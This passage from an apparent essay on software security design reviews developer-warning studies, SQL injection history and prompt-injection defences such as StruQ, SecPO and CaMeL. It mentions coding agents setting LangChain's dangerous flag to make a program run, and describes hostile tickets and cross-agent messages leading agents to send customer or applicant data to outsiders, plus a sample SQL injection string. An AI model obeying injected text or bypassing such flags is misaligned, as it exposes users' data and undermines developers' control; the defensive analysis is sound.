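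PyCrypto defaulted to an unsafe encryption mode, ECB, when developers didn't choose one. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which reveals patterns. The documentation didn't warn developers about this, and those who relied on the default never made a decision that a warning about choosing a mode could have interrupted.

The library cryptography.io has a simple layer called "recipes" and a detailed one called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. Participants could do the simpler tasks with recipes, but mostly needed hazmat for tasks that used separate public and private keys. Their odds of writing secure code with cryptography.io were 19 times their odds with PyCrypto on the simpler tasks, and about 1.5 times on the public-key tasks. The tasks differed as well as the layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name. But an alarming name, whether on a function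 or on one of LangChain's flags, can't keep developers from using something they need, and they then need help with the choices it involves.

Examples also need to explain their choices. The documentation for cryptography.io showed how to turn a password into a key with a random salt, an extra value that makes the result harder to guess, but didn't explain why the salt had to be random. Users of this library replaced it with a fixed value more often than other participants did.

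Acar and colleagues were most worried about false confidence. In 78 of 396 working solutions (about 20%), the participant believed the code was secure when it wasn't. Developers who make this mistake have no reason to consult a security page, so a vendor has to bring the warning to them.

The experiment compared whole libraries, including their documentation, so it can't isolate the effect of a simpler design. Dropout rates also differed between libraries, and the participants who persisted with Keyczar may have been unusually capable.

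### Examples that developers copy

Developers often look for an example before they read the documentation. *You Get Where You're Looking For*, a 2016 laboratory study by Acar and colleagues, examined how information sources affect the security of Android apps. According to a project page from the University of Maryland, developers who used Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, did worse on security tasks than those who used the official documentation. But they also produced more working code, as Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*. A vendor's careful documentation therefore competes with examples that give developers working code sooner.

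Fischer and colleagues tried to make code examples safer to use by building a version of Stack Overflow with nudges, which change how choices are presented but leave every option open. A machine-learning model identified insecure code, and the site displayed a warning beside it with links to similar secure examples. If a developer copied the insecure code anyway, a reminder appeared.

In the experiment, 27 people, mostly students, had an hour to complete five programming tasks. Sixteen used the site with nudges and 11 used it without them.

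The nudges clearly helped on two tasks. When participants had to create an encryption key, 84.6% of solutions were secure with nudges and 40% without. When they had to make a program accept only one server's certificate (the file that proves a server's identity), 76.9% were secure with nudges and 33.3% without. On a third task, choosing a cipher, both groups did well. On the remaining two tasks, the nudged group did somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance.

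The warnings didn't stop people from copying insecure code. In both groups, participants copied about one insecure example for every four secure ones. But the nudged participants tended to discard the insecure code before pasting it into their program. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder was probably responsible, since it appeared just after the copy. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the reminder's effect separately from that of the other nudges.

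Even clear warnings sometimes failed. In one task, developers had to choose a secure version of the protocol that protects web connections. More than 60% of the nudged group's solutions were insecure, and all of these came from examples the site had clearly marked as insecure.

Another task required a starting value for encryption that an attacker couldn't predict. Four of the insecure solutions came from examples that the site had wrongly recommended. In the others, participants had insecurely combined pieces of correctly recommended examples, for instance by using an empty list of bytes from unrelated code as the starting value. Developers of AI agents can make the same kind of mistake by combining tools that are each safe on their own.

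The links to better examples were the least effective nudge, with 22 clicks. A link gives the developer another page to read, whereas Gorski's warning showed the replacement directly.

### What happens when someone asks for security

Some developers leave out security because nobody asked for it. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired freelance programmers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They asked about half of the freelancers to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others. Naiakshina's team had given computer science students a similar task in two earlier experiments.

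A secure program doesn't store the password itself. It stores a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read the passwords. The table shows how many first submissions did this:

| Participants | Asked for secure storage | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

One sentence in the task made a large difference. It may have worked partly by showing that the client expected security, since ten freelancers said that a client who wants security should ask for it in the task description. Many of the students who had submitted insecure code claimed they would have done better for a real company, which is a common objection to laboratory experiments. But the freelancers thought they were working for a real company and often made the same omission.

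The request led developers to add some security, but often not enough. Naiakshina and colleagues counted any hash as secure. Of the 13 freelancers who met this low standard after being asked at the outset, five used MD5, a long-outdated method, without a salt. Another five scored six out of seven on the researchers' more detailed scale.

When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely. Of the 18 freelancers asked, 12 switched to a hash. Three used encryption that anyone with the key can reverse, and three used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters, so anyone can reverse it. One freelancer said of Base64, "It is very tough to decrypt". Another called the change "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes.

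Developers' accounts of their own behavior are also unreliable. Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure solution. Vendors therefore have reason to be wary of surveys in which developers say they read security warnings.

Vendors can't make this request directly because they don't write their customers' task descriptions. But they can add a requirement to a project template or checklist that customers use when commissioning an agent. The requirement has to be specific enough to rule out the equivalent of Base64.

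### When an AI assistant writes the code

In most of these experiments, people wrote or copied the code themselves, but models now write much of it. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password task to test whether asking for security still matters. They told some participants to use an AI tool of their choice, some to store the password securely, some to do both and some to do neither. All participants could use an AI tool, even if not told to.

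The first study had 21 students. This is how many submitted a working program that hashed the password:

| | Told to store the password securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use AI | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Not told to use AI | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

These groups are tiny, and most participants who weren't told to use AI never got their program to work, so the table partly shows that AI helped participants finish. A second study, with 80 freelancers, is better evidence about security. The request significantly improved their security scores, and telling them to use AI as well didn't weaken its effect. Freelancers who got both instructions also scored higher than participants who didn't use AI, but that comparison is less reliable because some participants chose whether to use AI.

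The recordings of the students show that they did not always use ChatGPT's good security advice. One student asked about checking passwords and got an answer that included BCrypt, a strong method of hashing them. The student adopted all the other suggestions but left out BCrypt. Two others asked for secure storage and also got a recommendation to use BCrypt, but had trouble installing it. They then asked for a method that needed no extra library, and ChatGPT gave them weaker code, in one case without a salt.

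Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI tools' suggestions about security, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. As with the freelancers who claimed they always protected passwords, their stated caution didn't predict what they did.

Yardim and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 students and professionals worked on security tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. Here too, precise prompts helped: skeptical participants who wrote them got code with fewer vulnerabilities. The assistant was an old OpenAI model, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models.

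Yardim's data are from 2023 and 2024, when participants mostly copied code out of a chat window. A current coding agent writes the program, runs it and reads the output, so it may see a library's warning before any person does. This could make warnings more effective, because an agent that reads "weak cipher, use this line instead" can make the change in seconds and doesn't get bored with warnings as a person might.

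Coding agents could also make some warnings useless. If LangChain's `allow_dangerous_requests` flag is missing, an agent told to get the program running can set it. The developer may then see only a working program, with the flag already set somewhere in the code.

The password experiments can't show which of these outcomes is more common. A vendor could find out quite cheaply by giving several coding agents the same task many times, with and without the warning, and counting how often the agents fix the problem, set the flag or tell the user. The vendor should repeat the test when new models come out.

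A secure default works even if no person or model reads the warning, as long as the generated code doesn't override the default. But models learn from published examples, and LangChain's tutorial sets the dangerous flag. A vendor that changes a default would therefore be wise to also correct its sample code and state the security requirement in any instructions it gives coding agents.

### Why repeated warnings lose their effect

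Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something the more often it happens. Gorski's experiment couldn't measure it because participants were seeing the warning for the first time. Web browsers provide better evidence because they warn the same people for years.

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used data recorded during normal Firefox and Chrome use to measure how often users continued past each type of browser warning. The data covered more than 25 million warnings. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) reports that users continued past about 70% of Chrome's SSL warnings, which concern problems with a site's encrypted connection.

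| Warning | How often users continued |
|---|---|
| Firefox: malware or phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome: malware or phishing | About 25% |
| Firefox: SSL | About 33% |
| Chrome: SSL | 70.2% |

Firefox users stopped nine times out of ten when the browser warned them about a malicious site, so people don't ignore all warnings. For Chrome's SSL warnings, researchers suggested that users were either disregarding valid warnings or being annoyed, and possibly fatigued, by invalid ones. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that they advised designers to limit the number of alerts. The difference between the browsers doesn't prove habituation, because their designs and users also differed.

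Later research on Chrome suggests that design can matter more than explanation. Gorski and colleagues describe experiments in which Chrome's designers couldn't get significantly more people to understand a warning's text, but got many more to heed it by visually steering them toward the safe choice. They also cite a Chrome study and a brain-scan study that found the risk of habituation falls after a week. An occasional warning therefore has a better chance of being heeded than one that appears several times an hour.

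Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more. But the approval rate alone doesn't show that they were careless. Most requests are for harmless things such as running a test, so a user who read every request and refused only the harmful ones might also approve 93%. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be better evidence. Vendors could measure it in an exercise by planting a few harmful requests among the ordinary ones, with participants' prior consent to a security test.

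Claude Code's sandbox addresses the cause of fatigue by cutting permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who would have received 100 in a day would get about 16. The figure doesn't measure whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully, but they have more time to do so. The sandbox also limits the damage from commands that run without a permission prompt.

Opt-in flags are nearly the opposite, because a developer may set one once and never see the message again. Habituation is therefore unlikely, but the developer also has only one chance to make the right decision. Gorski's warning was in between, because it reappeared each time the program ran until the developer fixed the code or turned the warning off.

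### What carries over to prompt injection

The encryption and password experiments all concern mistakes with a known fix. A developer can usually replace RC4 with AES without giving up any features. Fischer and colleagues found that for 99.37% of insecure encryption examples on Stack Overflow, the site also had a secure one for the same purpose. The developer of the shop's support agent has no such replacement. Removing the email tool would stop the theft, but the agent could no longer write to customers. A warning to give up a feature will probably persuade fewer people than the 73% persuaded in Gorski's experiment.

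Prompt injection risks are also harder for a library to detect. PyCrypto can detect with certainty that a program uses RC4, so Gorski's warning had no false alarms. An agent framework can detect that the shop's agent has three tools, but unless the developer labels the tools accurately, it cannot detect that strangers write the tickets or that the lookup returns private addresses. The framework could warn about every agent that has tools, but developers would soon learn to ignore a message that appears in every project.

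Vendors would do better to warn about narrower mistakes that have a good remedy. For example, if the shop's lookup tool lets the model choose any customer number, the framework could flag the line that allows this and offer code that limits lookups to the ticket's verified sender. The developer would still have to check that the change suits the application. This warning would closely resemble Gorski's, so it is reasonable to guess that developers would respond similarly.

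The password studies suggest that a manager should be equally specific. A developer told to "protect the agent from prompt injection" may just add a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in tickets, which, like Base64, is quick to add and looks like protection. "The agent must never send one customer's data to another" is harder to satisfy with a superficial fix, and a tester can check it.

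False confidence is likely to be at least as common with agents as with encryption, because an agent can handle hundreds of ordinary tickets correctly and still follow the instructions in a malicious one. A vendor could include a few malicious tickets in its sample project's tests. Developers who ran the tests would see their own agent try to send out the addresses, which might convince them more than a description of the attack. The experiments on encryption and passwords didn't include such a demonstration, so its effect on developers is unknown.

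## SQL injection and the adoption of parameterized queries

The experiments on warnings involved at most a few hundred people each, working on small tasks. The history of SQL injection covers more than 25 years of ordinary web development. For most of that time, developers had clear warnings and a reliable fix, yet many kept writing vulnerable code. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but the name alone is not a reason to expect a similar fix.

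### How a value becomes a command

Suppose the shop has a web page where customers enter their email address to see their details. The program builds a query in SQL, the language that most business databases use, by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT name, address FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

If a customer enters `ann@example.com`, the query ends with `WHERE email = 'ann@example.com'`, and the database returns Ann's details. The quotation marks show where the value begins and ends. An attacker can enter `' OR '1'='1` instead, which produces this:

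```
SELECT name, address FROM customers WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the value early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition, and the attacker gets every customer's name and address. The database has run a valid command correctly, with no record of which characters came from the developer.

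A parameterized query sends the command and the value separately:

```
database.execute(
    "SELECT name, address FROM customers WHERE email = ?", [email])
```

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `?`, where the value belongs.
2. The database works out the command's structure, which is to read one table and compare one column with one value.
3. The program sends the value.
4. The database compares the value with each stored email address. No customer has the address `' OR '1'='1`, so it returns nothing.

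By step 3, the database has finished looking for quotation marks and keywords, so nothing in the value can change the command. The developer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type.

Some libraries only imitate parameterized queries. By default, PDO, one of PHP's database interfaces, inserts the values into a MySQL query itself and sends a single string. The developer's code looks the same, but its safety depends on PDO escaping each value correctly.

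### What parameters can't cover

A parameter can stand only for a value, because the database needs the names of tables and columns in step 2, before any values arrive. If the shop lets staff choose how to sort a list, the developer can't use a parameter for the column name. The safe method is to offer fixed choices, so that "newest first" selects SQL that the developer wrote. The Apache Doris MCP server had this kind of flaw, because it placed an unchecked database name in front of the query.

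Parameters also don't determine who may see a record. If an attacker enters Ann's email address on the shop's page, the parameterized query returns Ann's details, so the page needs a login as well.

Parameterized queries also do not help when the untrusted party writes the whole command, as the model did with Anthropic's Postgres reference server. In that case, the developer has to limit what the database account can do.

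Parameterized queries also wouldn't stop the shop's hostile ticket, which gets the agent to make only valid requests.

### From escaping to safer interfaces

The first public description of SQL injection appeared on Christmas Day 1998 in the hacker magazine Phrack, in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998). eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies the author as Jeff Forristal. In eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009), Tom Cross of IBM's security research group said criminals had learned to exploit the technique broadly only in the previous year or so.

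Much of the early advice was to escape input, which means adding a character before each quotation mark so that the database reads the mark as part of the value. Escaping is easy to get wrong. In an example from *SQL Injection* in Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, a program puts a backslash before every quotation mark. An attacker enters a backslash followed by a quotation mark, and the program adds a second backslash. The database reads the two backslashes as one ordinary backslash, so the quotation mark ends the value.

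Developers also have to escape every value in every query, so a single omission can expose the database. Escaping doesn't protect a query that inserts a number without quotation marks. If the query ends with `WHERE id = ` and the attacker enters `0 OR 1=1`, the input contains no characters to escape.

PHP, the language behind many early websites, tried to do the escaping automatically. A feature called magic quotes, on by default, added backslashes to text from forms, web addresses and cookies. This protected some developers who had never heard of SQL injection, but PHP added the backslashes as soon as text arrived, whether or not it was going into a database. Customers named O'Brien could see their name displayed as O\'Brien. Developers who also escaped the text themselves got two sets of backslashes, and many turned the feature off. A program that relied on magic quotes became vulnerable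 when someone moved it to a server where the feature was off. PHP's maintainers deprecated magic quotes in 2009 and removed them in 2012.

MySQL, the database that many PHP sites used, introduced prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterized queries, in 2004. But PHP's original MySQL functions didn't support them and accepted only a complete query string. PHP's maintainers deprecated those functions in 2013 and removed them in 2015, so developers who relied on them had to rewrite their database code before they could use PHP 7. The replacements supported parameters but also accepted queries built by joining strings, so developers could change the function names and leave every injection flaw in place.

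Web frameworks made parameterized queries routine. In Django, a Python framework released in 2005, a developer finds a customer by email with `Customer.objects.filter(email=email)`. Django writes the SQL and passes the address as a parameter, so the safe query is also the shortest to write. Django still accepts handwritten SQL for unusual queries, and its own code sometimes has flaws. In 2022, its maintainers fixed one (CVE-2022-28346) that let attackers inject SQL through column aliases, which can't be passed as parameters because they are names.

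### Queries that don't compile

Google went further by making the unsafe method fail before the program can run. Its database interfaces accept a query only if it has the type `TrustedSqlString`. A type is a label that the programming language attaches to data. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, checks that each function receives the type it requires.

Trusted strings come from approved sources, mainly text that a developer typed into the source code. Developers can join trusted strings together, which lets them choose between several prepared sort orders. But the contents of a web form are an ordinary string, so joining them to a query produces another ordinary string, and the program doesn't compile. The developer finds out within seconds and has to use a parameter to continue.

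Unlike Django's interface, this design also protects developers who write SQL by hand. Google's engineers report that such designs have nearly eliminated SQL injection from the company's software. Google was unusually well placed to adopt them because it controls both its code and the tools that build it. A database library's maintainers could require the same type, but existing programs that pass ordinary strings would stop compiling.

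### Decline in websites, persistence in the rankings

In a December 2025 blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites. David C is a technical director at the NCSC. The best-known rankings give a more mixed picture:

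| Year | OWASP Top 10 (web application risks) | CWE Top 25 (software weaknesses) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | No new list | SQL injection first |
| 2017 | Injection of all kinds first | No new list |
| 2019 | No new list | SQL injection sixth |
| 2021 | Injection third | SQL injection sixth |
| 2023 | No new list | SQL injection third |
| 2025 | Injection fifth | SQL injection second |

After 2019, injection fell in OWASP's ranking and SQL injection rose in the CWE ranking, but neither ranking tracks the number of SQL injection flaws. OWASP ranks broad categories. In 2021, its injection category fell to third place even though OWASP had expanded it to include cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser.

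In 2011, the CWE list was based on a survey. Since 2019, its compilers have calculated it from the frequency and severity of published CVEs, so the fall from first to sixth may partly reflect the new method. A flaw in one company's own website normally doesn't get a CVE, but a flaw in a plugin that anyone can download often does. SQL injection could therefore become rare in websites and still rank second among CVEs. A weakness can also rise in a ranking because others fall.

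Serious attacks have continued. Criminals used SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to attack thousands of organizations. In March 2024, 20 years after MySQL introduced prepared statements, CISA and the FBI responded with an alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*. According to the alert, others had called SQL injection an "unforgivable" flaw since at least 2007.

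CISA and the FBI attribute the flaws to "software developers' inattention to security best practices", but they address their demands to senior executives. They want companies to review their code, enforce parameterized queries, and give developers libraries that "make the secure route the default one". This is a better remedy than telling developers to pay more attention, as they had been told for decades.

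### How much of the decline frameworks explain

No study seems to separate the effects of frameworks, scanners and training. All three spread during the same years, as did news of expensive breaches. Fewer small businesses also needed to write their own database code, because they could use hosted shops and website builders.

The dates suggest that informing developers wasn't enough to stop the attacks. SQL injection was publicly described in 1998 and MySQL had a fix in 2004, but by David C's account the attacks were still increasing until about 2010. Better defaults and approaches came after "a decade of compromises and data leaks". This timing is consistent with frameworks having had a large effect, although the breaches may also have motivated developers directly.

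Scanners can look for SQL injection flaws by searching source code for queries built from joined strings, or by sending quotation marks to a live website and checking for errors. They help only where someone runs them and fixes what they find, and every new query can introduce the flaw again. Attackers can also use automated tools to find vulnerable sites.

Training has a clearer role when developers work outside the framework's ordinary interface, because they need to know why a handwritten query is dangerous and why a parameter can't hold a column name. In its book on building secure systems, Google calls education the first and most important step, but adds that "even the best-trained engineers make mistakes". Google had many well-trained engineers and still found it worthwhile to change the interface.

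Frameworks probably did the most to reduce SQL injection, because they protect developers who have no training and never run a scanner. The experiments on encryption libraries also support this. A researcher could test it more directly by comparing the rates of SQL injection in handwritten and framework-generated queries across projects that use the same framework.

### The NCSC's argument against the analogy

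David C considers the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection dangerous because it leads people to expect the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and values separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states, "Databases do not guess whether user input is SQL". A language model, by contrast, processes everything as one sequence, so a label marking some of the text as data is only more input.

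*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026) supports this view with a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that lack an enforced separation between control and data. Such a model can't reliably recover where a piece of text came from, and untrusted text takes part in the calculations that determine the model's behavior. Training also covers only finitely many examples, while an attacker can express the same instruction in endless ways. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, and it doesn't cover other kinds of models or the ordinary code around a model.

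David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but they should assume that a model will sometimes be confused and limit the harm with safeguards that don't rely on a model.

David C repeats a rule, from an online discussion involving Simon Willison, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. When the shop's agent reads a customer's ticket, it could then do only what that customer may do. David C advises that a model may be the wrong tool for the job if a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after such measures.

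### StruQ: training a model to respect a boundary

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to give models something like a parameterized query. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison explicitly. An application using StruQ passes its instructions and data as two separate inputs.

The first part of StruQ is ordinary code that puts reserved markers between the instructions and the data, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because removing one copy can join the text on either side into another. An attacker therefore can't forge the boundary, much as a value in a parameterized query can't end early.

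The second part is training, in which half of the examples are ordinary. Most of the others have an extra instruction in the data, and the correct answer ignores that instruction. The analogy to parameterized queries fails here because the model learns a tendency to respect the boundary, but nothing forces it to.

StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten attacks on two small models, Llama and Mistral, to 2% or less, with almost no loss in the quality of their answers. Attacks optimized by a program for each case succeeded much more often. One type, which requires access to the model's internals, still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral.

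This habit is hard to train without side effects. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that a successor, SecAlign, made a model much worse at agent tasks. SecAlign's training examples always put the hostile instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In agent tasks, that was often the user's real request, and the model returned nothing. Placing the hostile text at the beginning in about half of the examples raised the success rate on ordinary agent tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

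Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *SecPO* that attacks adapted to Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeed more than 95% of the time in the worst cases. They attribute this to training that used only weak attacks and penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. The penalty was meant to keep the model useful, but it worked against the defense because the original model obeyed injected instructions.

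SecPO keeps the penalty but changes what it measures against. The target for an input with an injection is the original model's behavior on the same input without it:

target(answer | input with injection) = original(answer | same input without injection)

The researchers can calculate this during training because they added the injections themselves. They also trained on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example.

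| Qwen3.6-27B model | Useful tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Cases where at least one of 800 adapted attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 89.7% | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 90.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

These results are from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Meta-SecAlign looks safe in the third column but nearly useless in the fourth, so a vendor that published only the fixed-attack figure would badly mislead developers. SecPO is a big improvement, without visibly reducing usefulness. Creating the attacks and training a smaller model took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. Training this model on the saved attacks took 7 hours on eight.

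But 8.8% is still far from what developers expect of a parameterized query. They would not consider parameters a fix if a persistent attacker could break one database in eleven by rewording a value. SecPO also depends on the application labeling untrusted text correctly, so a developer who puts a ticket in the wrong input loses the protection.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is closer to a parameterized query because it doesn't rely on the model to respect a boundary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

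If a member of the shop's staff asks for a reply to ticket 512, the planning model might write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(512)
customer = look_up_customer(ticket.sender)
reply = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", ticket.text, customer)
send_email(ticket.sender, reply)
```

The planning model writes this plan before the ticket is opened, just as a database fixes the structure of a parameterized query before it receives the values. Only the quarantined model reads the malicious sentence, which can corrupt the wording of the reply but can't add a line to the plan that looks up ten other customers or emails an outside account.

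An attacker can still supply false data to a fixed plan. Suppose the program asked the quarantined model to find a customer number in the ticket and then looked up that number. The attacker could write someone else's number and receive that person's record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that hostile data could still corrupt what an agent passes to its tools even if instructions were kept separate from data. CaMeL can also enforce policies on where data may go, but someone has to write them. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), even CaMeL with policies reduced the success rate of attacks that used false data only from 49.1% to about 23%.

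An attacker may also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A plan might include closing a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website, even though the agent is still following its plan.

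### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, compared ten defenses on five models, using attacks that changed in response to each defense. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary task completion on four of the five models.

The same tests show why filtering resembles the old practice of escaping. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on the model GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. It also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which is more serious than the stray backslashes that magic quotes added to names like O'Brien.

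CaMeL's plan has to cover everything the task might need, so CaMeL does badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, it can plan almost nothing from a request to "deal with everything on my to-do list". Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams of agents on industrial tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning. For agents that operate a computer, Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

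CaMeL also takes more computing. According to *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL's designers reported that it used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an ordinary agent. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), tasks averaged 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds with no defense. Both works propose defenses that compete with CaMeL, and speed depends on the model and setup, but a customer waiting in a chat would notice a delay close to that long.

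### The old mistake between two agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that developers can bring back the original SQL mistake by connecting several CaMeL agents. In their demonstration, one agent fetched information about job applicants, and a coordinating agent asked another to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent's program joined the summary to its request:

```
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
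```

The summary included hostile text from the database. The third agent received it as part of a trusted request, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent was protected on its own, but the planning model treated the data as an instruction once it was joined to the request.

The fix closely resembles a parameterized query. One agent now calls another with two arguments, `message` for instructions and `variables` for data, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. The code that runs the program also rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's output. This is similar to Google's rule for trusted strings, except that the check happens at runtime.

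In tests on five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no defense to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the repair. The tests used fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the 0.0% rate doesn't prove immunity. The design is a better reason for confidence, because it gives hostile text no route into the instructions. On the industrial tasks, the repair lowered performance by an average of 3.2 percentage points beyond the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

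### The lesson for agent frameworks

Vendors can change their interfaces so that the safer code is also the easiest to write, even though they can't yet give developers a model that never treats data as instructions. An agent framework could require untrusted text to arrive as a separate argument, as CaMeL's extension does, and refuse to run a program that joins it to an instruction.

The same idea works for tools, with any model. In the shop's agent, `send_email` could accept only a `VerifiedRecipient`, a type that ordinary code creates from the account of the customer whose ticket the agent is handling. The tool would reject an address that the model copied from a ticket, because that address would be an ordinary string. The lookup tool would still need its own restriction. A developer who needs to email a new address could use a clearly named exception.

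Vendors should be careful about what they call a separate input for untrusted text. It looks just like a parameter in a database query, and web developers have learned to rely completely on parameters. If only the model's training enforces the separation, the documentation has to tell developers that it can fail. Otherwise, they may give the agent access that they would have withheld if they had expected some attacks to succeed.

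## PyTorch and MongoDB: replacing a warning with a safer default

PyTorch and MongoDB each relied on written warnings about an unsafe default before changing it. Changing it was harder than designing a new web framework in which the safe way of writing a query is the easiest, because working programs already relied on the old default.

### How a model file can run code

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Developers who use PyTorch save the weights to a file and read them back with the function `torch.load`. If the shop downloaded a model that sorts tickets by topic, its program might open the file this way.

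PyTorch stores these files in Python's pickle format. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Python carries out the instructions one at a time. Some import a function by name, and others call that function with values from the file. Legitimate files use this to build tables of numbers, but a malicious file can call the function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run during loading, so an attacker could control the shop's machine before the model sorts any tickets.

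In November 2022, PyTorch introduced a restricted mode, which developers turn on with `weights_only=True`. In this mode, a file can't import anything and can call only a short list of functions, mainly those needed to rebuild weights. PyTorch left the mode off by default for more than two years.

### From a documentation page to an error

PyTorch communicated the risk in three stages:

| Version | What an ordinary call to `torch.load` allowed | How developers learned of the risk |
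|---|---|---|
| Before 2.4 | Any code in the file could run | A warning in the documentation |
| 2.4 and 2.5, from July 2024 | Any code in the file could run | A notice when the program ran |
| 2.6 onward, from January 2025 | Only approved functions could run | An error if the file needed anything else |

An older edition of PyTorch's *torch.load* clearly warns that a malicious file can run any code, and advises "Only load data you trust." But trust is an unreliable test of whether a file is safe. When the maintainer mikaylagawarecki announced the new default in *BC-Breaking Change*, they gave the example of an intern at ByteDance who had put malicious code into saved models to sabotage the company's training runs. The intern's colleagues probably trusted those files.

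Like the warning Gorski's team tested, the notice in PyTorch 2.4 appeared when the code ran and recommended the safer setting, but it often reached someone who hadn't written the code. In the forum post *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, a user of OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper worries about a notice that appears at every installation. The call to `torch.load` was in Whisper's code, so the user could do little about the notice.

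The warning also appeared whether the file came from OpenAI or a stranger, which made it easy to dismiss. It was more useful as advance notice of the new default, since it gave maintainers about six months to find calls that would fail. PyTorch also offered TorchFix, which finds calls without an explicit setting. There seems to be no count of how many projects changed their code in that time.

### What the new default broke

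PyTorch (2025) described the change as an important security improvement that breaks backward compatibility. Files with ordinary weights still loaded, but files that contained a whole model as a Python object did not. Developers had to approve more functions to load files with certain other objects, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy.

Kellas and colleagues estimated how many models would have this problem by examining 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), the restricted mode would reject at least one model. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month, so even a default that suits most models can inconvenience many people.

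The error message lists two ways to load a rejected file. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the first is to set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but could let the file run any code. The second is to approve the specific function that the restricted mode rejected. The message limits both options to trusted sources, but it puts the more dangerous one first, and a developer in a hurry will probably try that one. PyTorch could improve the message just by reversing the order.

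Some projects restored the old behavior for all their users. The language-processing library flair turns off the restricted mode because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Users load models through flair's own function, so they don't see the unsafe setting. A proposed fix for FastSAM, a model that finds objects in images, adds `weights_only=False` to a function named `torch_safe_load`, on the grounds that the file came from the official source.

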